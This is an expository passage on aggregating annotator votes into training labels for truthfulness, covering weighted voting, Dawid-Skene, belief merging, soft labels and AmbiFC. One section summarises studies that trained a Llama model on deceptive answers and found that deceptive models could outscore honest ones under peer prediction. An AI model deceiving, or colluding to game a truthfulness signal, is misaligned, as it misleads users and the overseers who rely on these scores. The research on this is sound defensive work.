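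In the tap-water case, Annotator 1 accepts R and the other two reject it. Suppose Annotator 1 has a competence of 0.95 on R and the others have 0.7. Annotator 1's vote multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Each of the other votes divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so together they divide the odds by 5.44. The resulting odds are 3.49 to 1 in favour of R, a probability of 78%. The weights are 2.94 for Annotator 1 and 0.85 for each of the others, so Annotator 1's vote outweighs the other two combined.

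With these weights, Annotator 1 decides every hard label, and the label is right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for majority voting. The other two annotators can change only the confidence in that label, which is 99% if both agree with Annotator 1, 95% if they split, and 78% if both disagree. An annotator needs a competence above about 0.845 to outvote two annotators who each have a competence of 0.7.

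The 78% depends on even prior odds. If only one such claim in five were true, the odds would fall to 0.87 to 1 and R would get the label "false".

Developers rarely know annotators' competence exactly. They can estimate it by testing annotators on claims with known answers, but a short test is risky because an annotator with a competence of 0.7 has a 17% chance of answering all five questions correctly, and a perfect score gives an infinite logarithmic weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the share of correct answers minus one half, but this limits an expert's influence. When one annotator with a competence of 0.95 disagrees with three at 0.7, the expert wins under the logarithmic weights (2.94 to 2.54) but loses under the cautious ones (0.45 to 0.60). Developers can also start from a prior distribution over competence. If every level is equally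 likely beforehand, five correct answers out of five give an estimated competence of 6/7, about 0.86, and the weight stays finite.

### Estimating competence without known answers

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method that needs no test questions. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each correct label. The model can therefore represent an annotator who is better at recognising true claims than false ones.

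This flexibility is useful in fact-checking, where annotators seem to miss errors more often than they reject true claims. Suppose an annotator accepts 95% of true claims but also 40% of false ones. An acceptance multiplies the odds of "true" by 0.95/0.40, about 2.4, while a rejection divides them by 0.60/0.05, which is 12. One rejection therefore outweighs two acceptances from annotators with the same error rates.

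The model's central assumption, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that annotators' answers are independent of one another once the correct label is given. The algorithm usually starts from the majority labels and then alternates between two steps:

- **Annotators.** Treat the current labels as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
- **Labels.** Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label.

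It stops when the estimates converge. In an invented example, the same three annotators judge 100 claims. All three agree on 47 of them. Annotator 1 is the only dissenter on 11, Annotator 2 on 21, and Annotator 3 on the other 21. For simplicity, true and false claims are again equally common and equally hard.

Annotator 1 matches the majority label on 89 claims, and the others match it on 79 each. These figures imply that Annotator 1 has a 36% chance of being right on the 11 claims where both other annotators disagree. The algorithm stops treating the majority label as certain there, which lowers the estimated competence of Annotators 2 and 3 more than that of Annotator 1. Annotator 1's chance of being right on those 11 claims rises to 46% in the next round, passes 50% in the round after that and eventually reaches 78%. By then the estimated competences are 0.95 for Annotator 1 and 0.7 for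 each of the others, and the 11 labels have switched to Annotator 1's answers.

Here, it is essential to carry the probabilities from one round to the next. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a version that keeps only the most probable label in each round. In this example, that version would never move away from the majority labels, because 36% is below one half.

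The algorithm gets its information from patterns of agreement. Annotator 1 agrees with each of the others on 68 of the 100 claims, but they agree with each other on only 58. If two annotators have competences p and q and agree on a share a of the claims, then

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Three annotators give three such equations, enough to find their three competences. Two annotators are not enough, because if they agree on 68% of claims, their competences could be 0.95 and 0.7, or both could be 0.8. Where each claim has a single annotator, as in most of FEVEROUS, there is no agreement to measure.

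Even with three annotators, the same vote counts also fit competences of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.3 with every label reversed. The developer can't rule this out from the votes alone, so they have to assume that annotators are generally better than chance or check some answers independently.

When Dawid and Skene published their method, nobody had established whether the algorithm would converge or whether the votes determined the model's parameters, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) later proved how fast a version of it converges. Such proofs assume that the data fit the model. The algorithm returns a "correct" label whether or not one exists. For example, *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to decide how bored or frustrated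 people looked in short videos.

### Why the labels can still contradict each other

Both methods weight annotators by their records on other claims, so they do not satisfy independence. But they still set each label separately, without using the fact that R means "P and Q". The tap-water contradiction therefore remains unless one annotator outweighs the other two.

Replacing the hard labels with probabilities doesn't remove the conflict. If all three annotators have a competence of 0.7 and the prior odds are even, the votes give P and Q a probability of 70% each and R a probability of 30%. But if P and Q are each 70% likely, the probability that both are true must be at least 40%.

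### Choosing the nearest consistent set

Computer scientists had a similar problem with databases and sensors that contradict one another. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews belief merging, which combines information from several sources into one consistent description. The developer states a constraint, here that R is true exactly when P and Q are both true, and considers only sets of labels that satisfy it. A distance-based rule then picks the set closest to the annotators' judgment sets.

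The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of claims on which two judgment sets differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies it to a court case with the same votes as the tap-water example.

| Candidate labels | Distance to Annotator 1 | Distance to Annotator 2 | Distance to Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R all true | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
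| Only P true | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Q true | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| None true | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority labels (P and Q true, R false) have a total of only 3, but they violate the constraint. When the majority labels are consistent, the rule always selects them.

The three sets that tie at 4 are the annotators' own judgment sets. The rule excludes the set in which every claim is false, but it does not settle any of the three claims, because each is true in at least one of the tied sets and false in at least one other. Requiring consistency therefore limits the possible combinations of labels but does not determine which one is correct.

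The tie also explains why the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures disagree about R. The distance rule is the member of Hartmann and colleagues' family that gives a conclusion the same weight as a premise (t = 1), which is exactly where R switches from "true" to "false". To get a single answer, the developer has to use something besides these votes. Multiplying each annotator's distances by a competence weight would break the tie, but with these votes any difference in weight means that all three final labels are those of the annotator with the highest weight.

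Changing the distance also breaks the tie. Duddy and Piggins objected in 2012, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. Annotators 1 and 2 disagree about Q, and this alone forces them to disagree about R, but the Hamming distance counts two differences. Duddy and Piggins count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one judgment set into the other, which here is one. Under their distance, accepting all three claims scores 2, accepting only P or only Q scores 3, and rejecting everything scores 4. Accepting all three has the lowest score, which matches the result of the premise-based procedure.

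A developer can also replace the distance with a model of how the votes arose. Suppose P and Q are unrelated and each equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and each annotator judges them independently, is correct on each with probability 0.7, and deduces R from those judgments. Given the votes, P and Q are each 70% likely to be true, and there is a 49% chance that both are. "All three true" is then the most probable set, since "only P" and "only Q" have 21% each and "none" has 9%. But R is true only if both P and Q are, so it is 51% likely to be false. The best consistent set and the best label for R can therefore differ even when the developer knows exactly how the annotators err.

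An aggregation method also has to combine distances across annotators. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) contrasts operators that satisfy the group as a whole with arbitration operators, which try to satisfy each member as far as possible. In one of its examples, two candidates both have a total distance of 3, the first with distances of 3, 0 and 0 and the second with 2, 1 and 0. An arbitration operator prefers the second because its distances are more even. There is no reason to spread distance evenly among annotators when building a training target for truthfulness, though doing so may suit flat owners deciding what to build.

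Distance-based rules require someone to write down how the claims are connected, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of claims. Twenty claims have up to about a million combinations of labels. A less demanding rule considers only the judgment sets that annotators submitted and picks the one closest to the rest. For the tap-water votes, it produces the same three-way tie.

### Social choice rules in linguistic annotation

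Few researchers have tried methods from social choice theory on real annotations. Endriss and Fernández (2013) did so in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, using 800 pairs of texts. For each pair, ten crowd workers had judged whether one text followed from the other. Exactly half the pairs were "true" in the expert key.

Endriss and Fernández argue that independence is undesirable in annotation, because a person's other answers reveal their biases. Their bias-correcting rules give less weight to a label that an annotator uses often. In the simplest version, if someone answers "false" to eight items out of ten, each of their "false" labels has a weight of 0.2 and each "true" label has a weight of 0.8.

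They also tested a greedy consensus rule. It finds the item with the strongest majority, fixes the majority's label for that item, and drops annotators who have disagreed with more than a set number of the labels fixed so far. It then repeats the process with the remaining annotators.

| Rule | Agreement with the expert key |
|---|---|
| Majority, ties count as "true" | 87.5% |
| Majority, ties broken at random | 89.7% |
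| Majority, ties count as "false" | 91.9% |
| Three bias-correcting rules | 90.8% to 91.5% |
| Greedy consensus, no disagreement allowed | 86.6% |
| Greedy consensus, up to 15 disagreements allowed | 92.5% |

The best rule beat random tie-breaking by only about 22 items out of 800, and Endriss and Fernández had tried several tolerance levels. Majority voting with ties counted as "false" did better than every bias-correcting rule, probably because the workers answered "true" 57% of the time when only half the items were true. But a developer without the answer key wouldn't know which way to break the 65 ties, and the bias-correcting rules produced no ties.

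The strict consensus rule did badly because it kept only 46 of the 164 annotators. The lenient one kept 156, which suggests that removing a few outliers helps more than searching for people who agree perfectly. Most annotators had labelled just 20 items, so there was little evidence about any one of them.

Endriss and Fernández also described distance-based rules, but did not test them because the 800 items had no logical links. Their experiment therefore does not show whether such rules produce better labels for linked claims. They doubt that every linguistic question has a hidden true answer, and regard the collective label as the view of a community of speakers. According to the ILLC, the Amsterdam institute where they work, a 2014 follow-up added two tasks (identifying the senses of prepositions and classifying questions in dialogue) and a rule that tracks annotators' accuracy.

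### When annotators share mistakes

All the weights above assume that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose Annotator 1 has a competence of 0.8, and Annotators 2 and 3 have 0.7 but copy their answers from the same website. When they contradict Annotator 1, the weighted vote counts their answer twice and gives Annotator 1 a 42% chance of being right. Their shared answer is only one piece of evidence, so the correct figure is 63%.

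Estimating competence from the votes makes this worse. Annotators 2 and 3 always agree with each other, while Annotator 1 agrees with them 62% of the time. The only better-than-chance solution to the equation for agreement rates counts copying as accuracy, giving the copiers a competence of 100% and Annotator 1 a competence of 62%.

Language models that label text in place of people are likely to make the same mistakes because their training data and designs are similar. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give each pair of AI judges a number that measures how strongly they tend to vote together, beyond what the correct label explains. They use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The numbers can differ between true and false items in the fuller version of the model, but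 not in the simpler one.

In one of their examples, the first and third of three judges usually vote alike. On one item the votes are no, yes and yes. A calculation that uses each judge's correct error rates but assumes the judges are independent gives "true" a probability of 96.8%, while the real probability is 3.8%.

The example proves that correct error rates are not enough, but it is extreme. The first and third judges accept over 90% of false items and fewer than 30% of true ones, so they are much worse than chance. The pattern "no, yes, yes" occurs in only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86% to 84%.

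A theorem in the same paper describes a case in which every judge is better than chance. On true items the judges vote nearly as a block, usually for the right answer but sometimes for the wrong one. On false items a moderate majority votes "false". A rule that assumes the judges are independent keeps mislabelling the true items on which the block is wrong, however many judges the developer adds. A rule that accounts for the dependence treats a very lopsided vote in either direction as a sign that the item is true, and its error rate approaches zero as judges are added.

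Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six judges, including two Claude models and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks. They fitted each weighted method to the judges' votes without using the correct labels.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
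| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Weighting alone added one to three percentage points, and modelling the dependence added another seven or eight. The summary task is closest to truthfulness because the incorrect summaries contained factual inconsistencies. For toxicity, the "correct" label was itself decided by a vote among at least five people.

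These gains may be hard to reproduce with human annotators. The six AI judges form 15 pairs and could each label thousands of items, whereas two crowd workers may have only a few items in common. A developer can at least prevent some shared mistakes by giving annotators different sources to start from.

### Paying for informative reports

Weighting takes the votes as given, but payment can influence how people vote. Paying annotators for agreeing with the majority discourages them from reporting unusual evidence. Suppose one claim in ten is true and each annotator's evidence is correct 80% of the time. Annotator 1 finds evidence that R is true. Since true claims are rare, R still has only a 31% chance of being true, and most colleagues who answer honestly will probably find evidence against it. Annotator 1 can therefore expect to earn more by answering "false". The scheme would also pay everyone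 in full if they all answered "false" to every question without reading it.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, pays for reports that help to predict other people's reports. One version scores Annotator 1 by

log(probability of a colleague's answer, given Annotator 1's report) − log(probability of that answer without it).

In the example, a colleague answers "true" 26% of the time overall, but 38% of the time when Annotator 1's evidence points to "true". An honest "true" therefore helps predict the colleague's answer, and its expected score is about +0.04, compared with about −0.04 for a dishonest "false". Answering "false" to everything scores zero, because a constant answer doesn't help predict the colleague's answers.

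Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this score to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. Another theorem allows different priors if the pool of models is large and varied. These results concern honesty and don't guarantee correct answers, because annotators who have all read the same misleading page can report honestly and predict one another well but still all be wrong.

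For the training experiment, the researchers damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge restored less. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so the experiment shows only that the method can repair a damaged model.

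Peer prediction works worst in the subjects where it is needed to train models for factual truthfulness. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores also depend on who else is answering. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive. The method resisted this better with a much smaller expert, but it has no general guarantee against collusion.

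Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models together on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Every other model then trained on its own answer, with a larger update if that answer did little to predict the reference. After five rounds, average accuracy had risen by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Feng and colleagues report that neither ordinary self-training nor training on majority answers explains the gains.

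Their explanation is also doubtful. They say the larger updates fix answers that fit poorly with the reference. But training a model on its own answer normally makes that answer more likely, so their formula reinforces the least predictive answers most. The reference is also the output of one model that was given the others' work, and if it repeats an error they all share, the score won't reveal it.

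## Using the share of votes as the label

A developer can also leave a split vote unresolved and use the vote shares as the training target, which is called soft-label training. In the tap-water case, the target for R is one third "true". The developer doesn't have to estimate anyone's competence or write down how the claims are connected.

### What the loss rewards

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's output p equals the vote share t, because its slope at p is

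(p − t) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below t and positive when p is above t. For R, with natural logarithms, the loss is 0.64 at an output of one third, 0.84 at 10% and 1.54 at 1%. No model can get below 0.64, which is the entropy of the vote, a measure of how divided the vote is. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same holds for more than two categories, because the loss equals the entropy of the vote plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between vote and output, which is zero only when the two distributions match.

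Training on one random annotator's answer has the same optimum as training on the share of votes. Suppose the training program picks one of the three annotators at random each time it comes to R and uses that person's answer as a hard label. The loss is −log p a third of the time and −log(1 − p) the rest of the time, so its average equals the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of categories. Individual training steps become noisier, especially on items where annotators disagree most, but the noise averages out over many draws.

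The program has to keep drawing new labels throughout training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained models on small photographs that many people had labelled. When they drew a new label on every pass through the data, the loss against the full vote was 0.50. When they kept each drawn label for 50 passes, it rose to 0.67. A dataset such as FEVEROUS has one annotator per claim, so each label is like a single draw that never changes. A model can still learn vote shares from it by generalising across similar claims, but with enough passes it may memorise each claim's one answer.

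Training on majority labels doesn't teach the model to predict the share of votes. Suppose each annotator independently accepts each of many claims with a probability of one third, and the model can't tell the claims apart. If each label comes from one annotator, 33% of the labels are "true". With a majority vote of three annotators, 26% are, with 11 annotators 12%, and with 101 close to zero. The model learns to output these rates, so majority voting pushes it towards certainty, and adding annotators pushes it further. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's main comparison, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points after training on majority labels and 2 points after training on soft labels or random draws, while accuracy differed by only about one point. The effect was smaller in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*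 (2026), which reports an average confidence of 92% with majority labels and 89% with soft labels on another set of images.

### Coherent shares and contradictory statements

In the tap-water case, one third of the annotators accept both P and Q, one third accept only P, and one third accept only Q. These shares add up to 1, like the probabilities of three mutually exclusive possibilities. The support for each claim is the sum of the shares that accept it, which gives 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for R. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, point out that vote shares always obey the laws of probability if each person's judgments are complete and consistent. The latent-truth probabilities for the same votes (70%, 70% and 30%) broke those laws because the calculation treated each claim separately.

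The guarantee holds only if the same people judge all the linked claims. If different groups judge them, the shares could be 100% for P, 100% for Q and 0% for R, which no set of probabilities allows. A trained model also matches its targets only approximately, so its outputs can be slightly incoherent even when the targets are coherent.

The contradiction returns when the model has to classify claims as true or false. If it classifies a claim as true whenever its output is above one half, it classifies P and Q as true and R as false, which is the discursive dilemma again. The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, is a similar problem. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who believes everything that is more than 99% likely therefore believes that each ticket will lose, and also believes that one will win. Raising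 the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold short of certainty.

Dietrich and List trace the two problems to a common source. They look for a rule that turns probabilities into beliefs and meets four conditions:

- It works for any coherent set of probabilities.
- The beliefs are consistent, and for every claim they include either the claim or its negation.
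- Whether the rule accepts a claim depends only on that claim's probability.
- If every claim already has a probability of 0 or 1, the beliefs match.

A developer could also use a rule of this kind to aggregate votes by giving it the vote shares, and it would treat all annotators alike. The impossibility theorems for judgment aggregation therefore apply to it.

Three claims are enough to show the conflict: "the January sample was too high", "the July sample was too high" and "the two samples gave the same result". If the first two each have a probability of 50% and the third is certain, the rule must accept both of the first two or neither. If the third is instead certainly false, the rule must accept exactly one of them. But its verdicts on the first two can't differ between these cases, because their probabilities are the same. With three annotators, the rule that labels a claim "true"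 when an odd number of them accept it avoids this conflict only because three votes never split evenly.

Only one rule meets all four conditions for P, Q and R. It accepts claims that are certain and denies all others, so it would call P false even at a probability of 99%. No lower threshold works. Suppose a probability of 90% were enough to accept P and Q. If both have 90%, the probability of R can be as low as 80%, and the rule must still accept R because R follows from them. But then 80% must also be enough for P, because P and R have the same probability when Q is certain. Repeating the argument lowers the sufficient probability to 60%, then 20%, then zero.

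This argument doesn't rely on completeness, so it still applies if the model may stay silent on some claims but must assert whatever follows from its assertions. If the model may also leave consequences unstated, the (k − 1)/k threshold for votes works for probabilities too. For P, Q and R, the model must be more than two thirds sure of a claim to assert it. In the tap-water case it would then assert nothing, since P, Q and "not R" each have a probability of exactly two thirds. If P and Q were independent and each 80% likely, it would assert both and stay silent on R, which would be 64% likely.

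The same formula helps when a developer can't list all the links between claims. A threshold above 90% rules out contradictions among any ten or fewer claims, however they are connected. Contradictions among more than ten claims, like the lottery, can still occur, but Dietrich and List regard them as easier to tolerate because they are less blatant than believing a claim and its negation.

They would prefer to give up either completeness or the condition that each verdict depends on one probability. The second choice permits premise-based reasoning, which can lead to impossible conclusions. Suppose exactly two of three samples were too high, but nobody knows which two. Each sample has a two-thirds chance of being too high, so a rule that accepts any claim with a probability above one half and then deduces the consequences would conclude that all three were too high. A model that only reported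 probabilities would avoid these problems, because they arise when a probability is turned into a flat statement.

### What averaging gives up

A vote share is the simplest case of linear pooling, which averages people's probabilities for a claim, sometimes with unequal weights. A "yes" counts as a probability of 1 and a "no" as 0. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem about linear pooling that Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved. Suppose there are more than two possible situations, the group's probability for each claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim, and the group adopts any opinions that all its members share. Then the group's probability must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every claim.

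The first requirement is independence, which allowed only dictatorships when the output had to be "true" or "false" and the agenda was rich enough. Here it allows every weighted average, including the one with equal weights. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the theorem to all non-nested agendas. A nested agenda is a single chain of claims, such as "above 20 micrograms" and "above 10 micrograms". P, Q and R don't form such a chain, so the extension covers them.

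Fixed weights are a significant restriction, because one annotator may understand laboratory results and another the law. Suppose a developer uses only Annotator 2 for the probability of P, only Annotator 3 for Q, and all three equally for R. P and Q then each get a probability of 100% and R gets 33%, which is incoherent.

Averaging also creates connections between claims that nobody believed were connected. In the next example, two experts give probabilities for P and Q, and each considers the two claims independent.

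| | P | Q | R (both true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If P and Q were unrelated in the averaged opinion, R would have a probability of 25%. Its probability is instead 41%, so learning that P is true raises the probability of Q from 50% to 82%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, cite a proof by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group with this defect would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Dietrich and List are less troubled, noting that many other pooling methods have the same defect and that a group has little reason to preserve accidental independence. The 82% also makes sense to someone who thinks one of the two experts is right about everything but doesn't know which, because the truth of P would then favour Expert 1.

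The example also shows that averaging conflicts with Bayesian updating, because the result depends on which is done first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits this point to Dalkey. If both experts learn that P is true before their opinions are averaged, neither changes their opinion of Q, and the average stays at 50%. If the developer averages first and then updates on P, the probability of Q is 82%.

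Something similar can happen with votes. Suppose the annotators read a laboratory table that proves P. Annotator 3, who doubted only P, would presumably accept R, raising support for R from one third to two thirds. A model that had learned the original shares perfectly and updated on P using the laws of probability would instead give R a probability of one half.

Geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities for each possible situation and takes a root, does agree with Bayesian updating. In the table's example, it gives R 25% and leaves Q at 50% after learning about P. But it needs graded probabilities from annotators. If one person assigns a possibility zero, its pooled probability is also zero, and in the tap-water case every possibility gets a zero from at least one of the three annotators.

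Averaging claim by claim also ignores what a person's other answers reveal about their judgment. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) imagines someone who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. A professor who thinks Nixon is probably an extraterrestrial shouldn't have much influence on the question of his address, but if the weights are fixed, that professor's influence stays the same.

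### A vote share is not a probability of truth

Suppose ten annotators judge a claim independently, each is right with probability 0.7, and true and false claims are equally common. Seven accept the claim and three reject it. Three of the acceptances cancel the three rejections, and each of the remaining four multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3. The odds are then about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If 100 such annotators split 70 to 30, the claim is almost certainly true, but the soft label is 70% in both cases.

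The same seven-to-three split can justify very different probabilities.

| Circumstances | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Competence 0.7, even prior odds | 97% |
| Competence 0.6, even prior odds | 84% |
| Competence 0.7, one such claim in ten is true | 77% |
| The seven copied one web page and the three another, each page equally reliable; even prior odds | 50% |

Dietrich and List make the same point about probabilities. If several experts each reach 90% from a much lower starting point, using separate private evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure, because it has more evidence than any member. An average can never exceed the highest individual probability. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less sure, although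 the news seems to be a reason to become more sure. If the two had separate evidence and even prior odds, combining their evidence would give 99.9%. Dietrich and List conclude that averaging probabilities (linear pooling) can be justified as a fair procedure for representing opinions, but not as a way of finding the truth.

A model trained on vote shares can therefore be underconfident about facts. Let c be the annotators' competence and x the probability that a claim is true, given everything the model has read. The expected share of acceptances is

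xc + (1 − x)(1 − c).

If competence is 0.7, a model that could recognise every true claim would still learn to output 70% for true claims and 30% for false ones. An output of 60% would correspond to a 75% probability of truth. A developer who knows c can reverse the formula to recover the probability of truth, but only by assuming that competence is the same for all claims and that each claim has one correct answer.

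The second assumption fails if the claim is ambiguous. Suppose one household's sample was above the limit and the yearly average was below it. Seven annotators take "broke the limit" to mean that any single sample was above it and accept the claim, while three take it to mean that the average was and reject it. All ten are right on their own reading. The facts about the water are not in doubt, so the 70% measures only how people read the sentence. A model that reported a 70% chance of a violation would be misleading, since an accurate answer would give both results.

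Even with thousands of annotators, a developer can't tell from the share of votes whether annotators disagree because some made mistakes or because the claim is ambiguous. If a true claim is clear and each annotator has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, about 70% will vote that it is true. The share will also be about 70% if the claim is ambiguous and 70% of people read it in the way that makes it true. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to ask annotators for their reasons or their evidence.

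### AmbiFC, a fact-checking dataset that keeps every vote

AmbiFC (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of soft labels on factual claims. Crowd workers wrote the claims by rephrasing yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Others then read a Wikipedia page in passages of up to 20 sentences and marked each sentence, and the passage as a whole, as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. Two people judged each passage, and three more joined if either found support or refutation. The dataset has 51,369 claim-passage pairs, covering 10,722 claims.

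Annotators could flag a supporting or refuting verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as still relevant. The researchers put every pair with either flag into an "uncertain" subset, which holds just over half the data, and the rest into a "certain" subset.

Krippendorff's α for the verdict on a passage was 0.49 overall. It was 0.82 in the certain subset, but most of those passages had only the first two judgments, both neutral. It was 0.55 among certain passages with at least five judgments and 0.21 in the uncertain subset. At least one person saw support and another saw refutation in 22% of the uncertain passages and in 11% of the certain ones with five or more judgments. Carelessness probably explains only part of this disagreement, because annotators had departed from the guidelines 3.2% of the time in the work that the researchers reviewed by hand.

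People who reached different verdicts had often relied on different sentences. On contested passages, agreement on the choice of evidence sentences (α) was 0.26 across all annotators and 0.57 among those who gave the same verdict. In FEVEROUS, annotators could differ because they had found different pages, but here everyone was given the same passage.

To find the causes, Glockner and colleagues examined 384 pairs and recorded whether the verdict depended on something that the text left unstated. They tested six kinds of inference, and all six went with lower agreement. Three had the largest effects:

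- **Vagueness.** The claim is "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK", and the passage says that they occasionally circulate in Britain. The verdict depends on whether "can" means "are able to" or "are legally allowed to".
- **Underspecification.** The claim is "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", and the passage says that keeping one is legal in Britain. The claim doesn't name a country.
- **Probabilistic reasoning.** The claim is "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth", and the passage says that most adults have four but some have more. The passage makes the claim likely without stating it.

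The other three were implied meanings, assumed facts, and doubts about whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Together with control variables such as text length and the presence of a negation, the six explained 37% of the variation in agreement. Glockner and colleagues conclude that disagreement signals ambiguity rather than noise. That is stronger than their analysis supports, since most of the variation remains unexplained and one person classified nearly all the pairs. The wisdom-teeth claim also counts against this conclusion, because it has one answer and annotators differed over how much the passage proves, not over an ambiguity like the skunk claim's.

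Single labels discard many of these judgments. With labels from Dawid and Skene's method, 6.6% of the annotations in the certain part of the test set disagreed with the label, compared with 33% in the uncertain part.

The researchers then compared ways of training the same language model. A whole-passage model predicts the verdict from the full passage. An evidence-first model selects the relevant sentences and predicts the verdict from those alone. The scores below measure how closely the predicted distribution matches the annotators' votes, with 1 for a perfect match. If the annotators split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 80 to 20, the score is 0.8.

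| Training method | Evidence-first | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| Single labels, with confidence rescaled afterwards | 0.795 | 0.783 |
| Several labels allowed per passage | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Soft labels | 0.826 | 0.826 |

Soft labels gave the best match with either design. Rescaling, which softens all of a trained model's outputs by the same factor, closed about half the gap for the evidence-first model and under a third for the other. Part of the benefit therefore comes from lower confidence overall, and the rest comes from learning which passages people dispute.

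The two designs tied on this measure, but the evidence-first model also shows which sentences led to its verdict. Its weakness is in choosing those sentences. Its score with soft labels rose to 0.867 when the researchers gave it the sentences that annotators had marked.

Training on contested examples helped. A model trained only on the certain subset scored 0.64 on uncertain passages, compared with 0.75 for one trained on everything. Even so, the soft-label model often missed dissent. Its probability for "refuted" was off by an average of 0.19 when someone had chosen that verdict, compared with 0.04 when no one had.

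All these scores compare the model with its annotators, so they can't show whether soft labels make it more truthful. On the certain subset, where a single label is a more reasonable standard, Glockner and colleagues report that both designs reach about 94% accuracy with single-label training, which leaves little room for soft labels to improve it.

### Soft labels on related tasks

Singh and colleagues compared majority labels with soft labels on three datasets. ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, is the closest to fact-checking. Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3%, measured against the majority verdict. Accuracy hardly changed on the image and politeness datasets. The KL divergence from the annotators' votes fell by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness and 32% on images. Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average of all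 three, but their figures average about 20%.

They also measured whether the model was less certain about the sentence pairs that divided people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model was still often confident where people disagreed. They trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, so training the whole model might work better.

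Few fact-checking datasets have close to 100 votes per claim. If 70% of all potential annotators would accept a claim, three chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time, and five will all agree 17% of the time. In those cases the soft label shows no disagreement. In AmbiFC, when two people both called an uncertain passage neutral, there was a 21% chance that not everyone would. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that with only five votes per image, training on one vote at a time worked slightly better than training on the five-vote share, but they ran each setting only five times, too few for the differences to remain significant after a strict statistical correction.

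Relying on a single vote is even riskier. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five new annotators judge whether a sentence follows from a picture, using items that originally had one label each. The new majority was "neutral" for 23% of items originally labeled "follows" and 15% of those labeled "contradicts". Labels rarely changed from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse.

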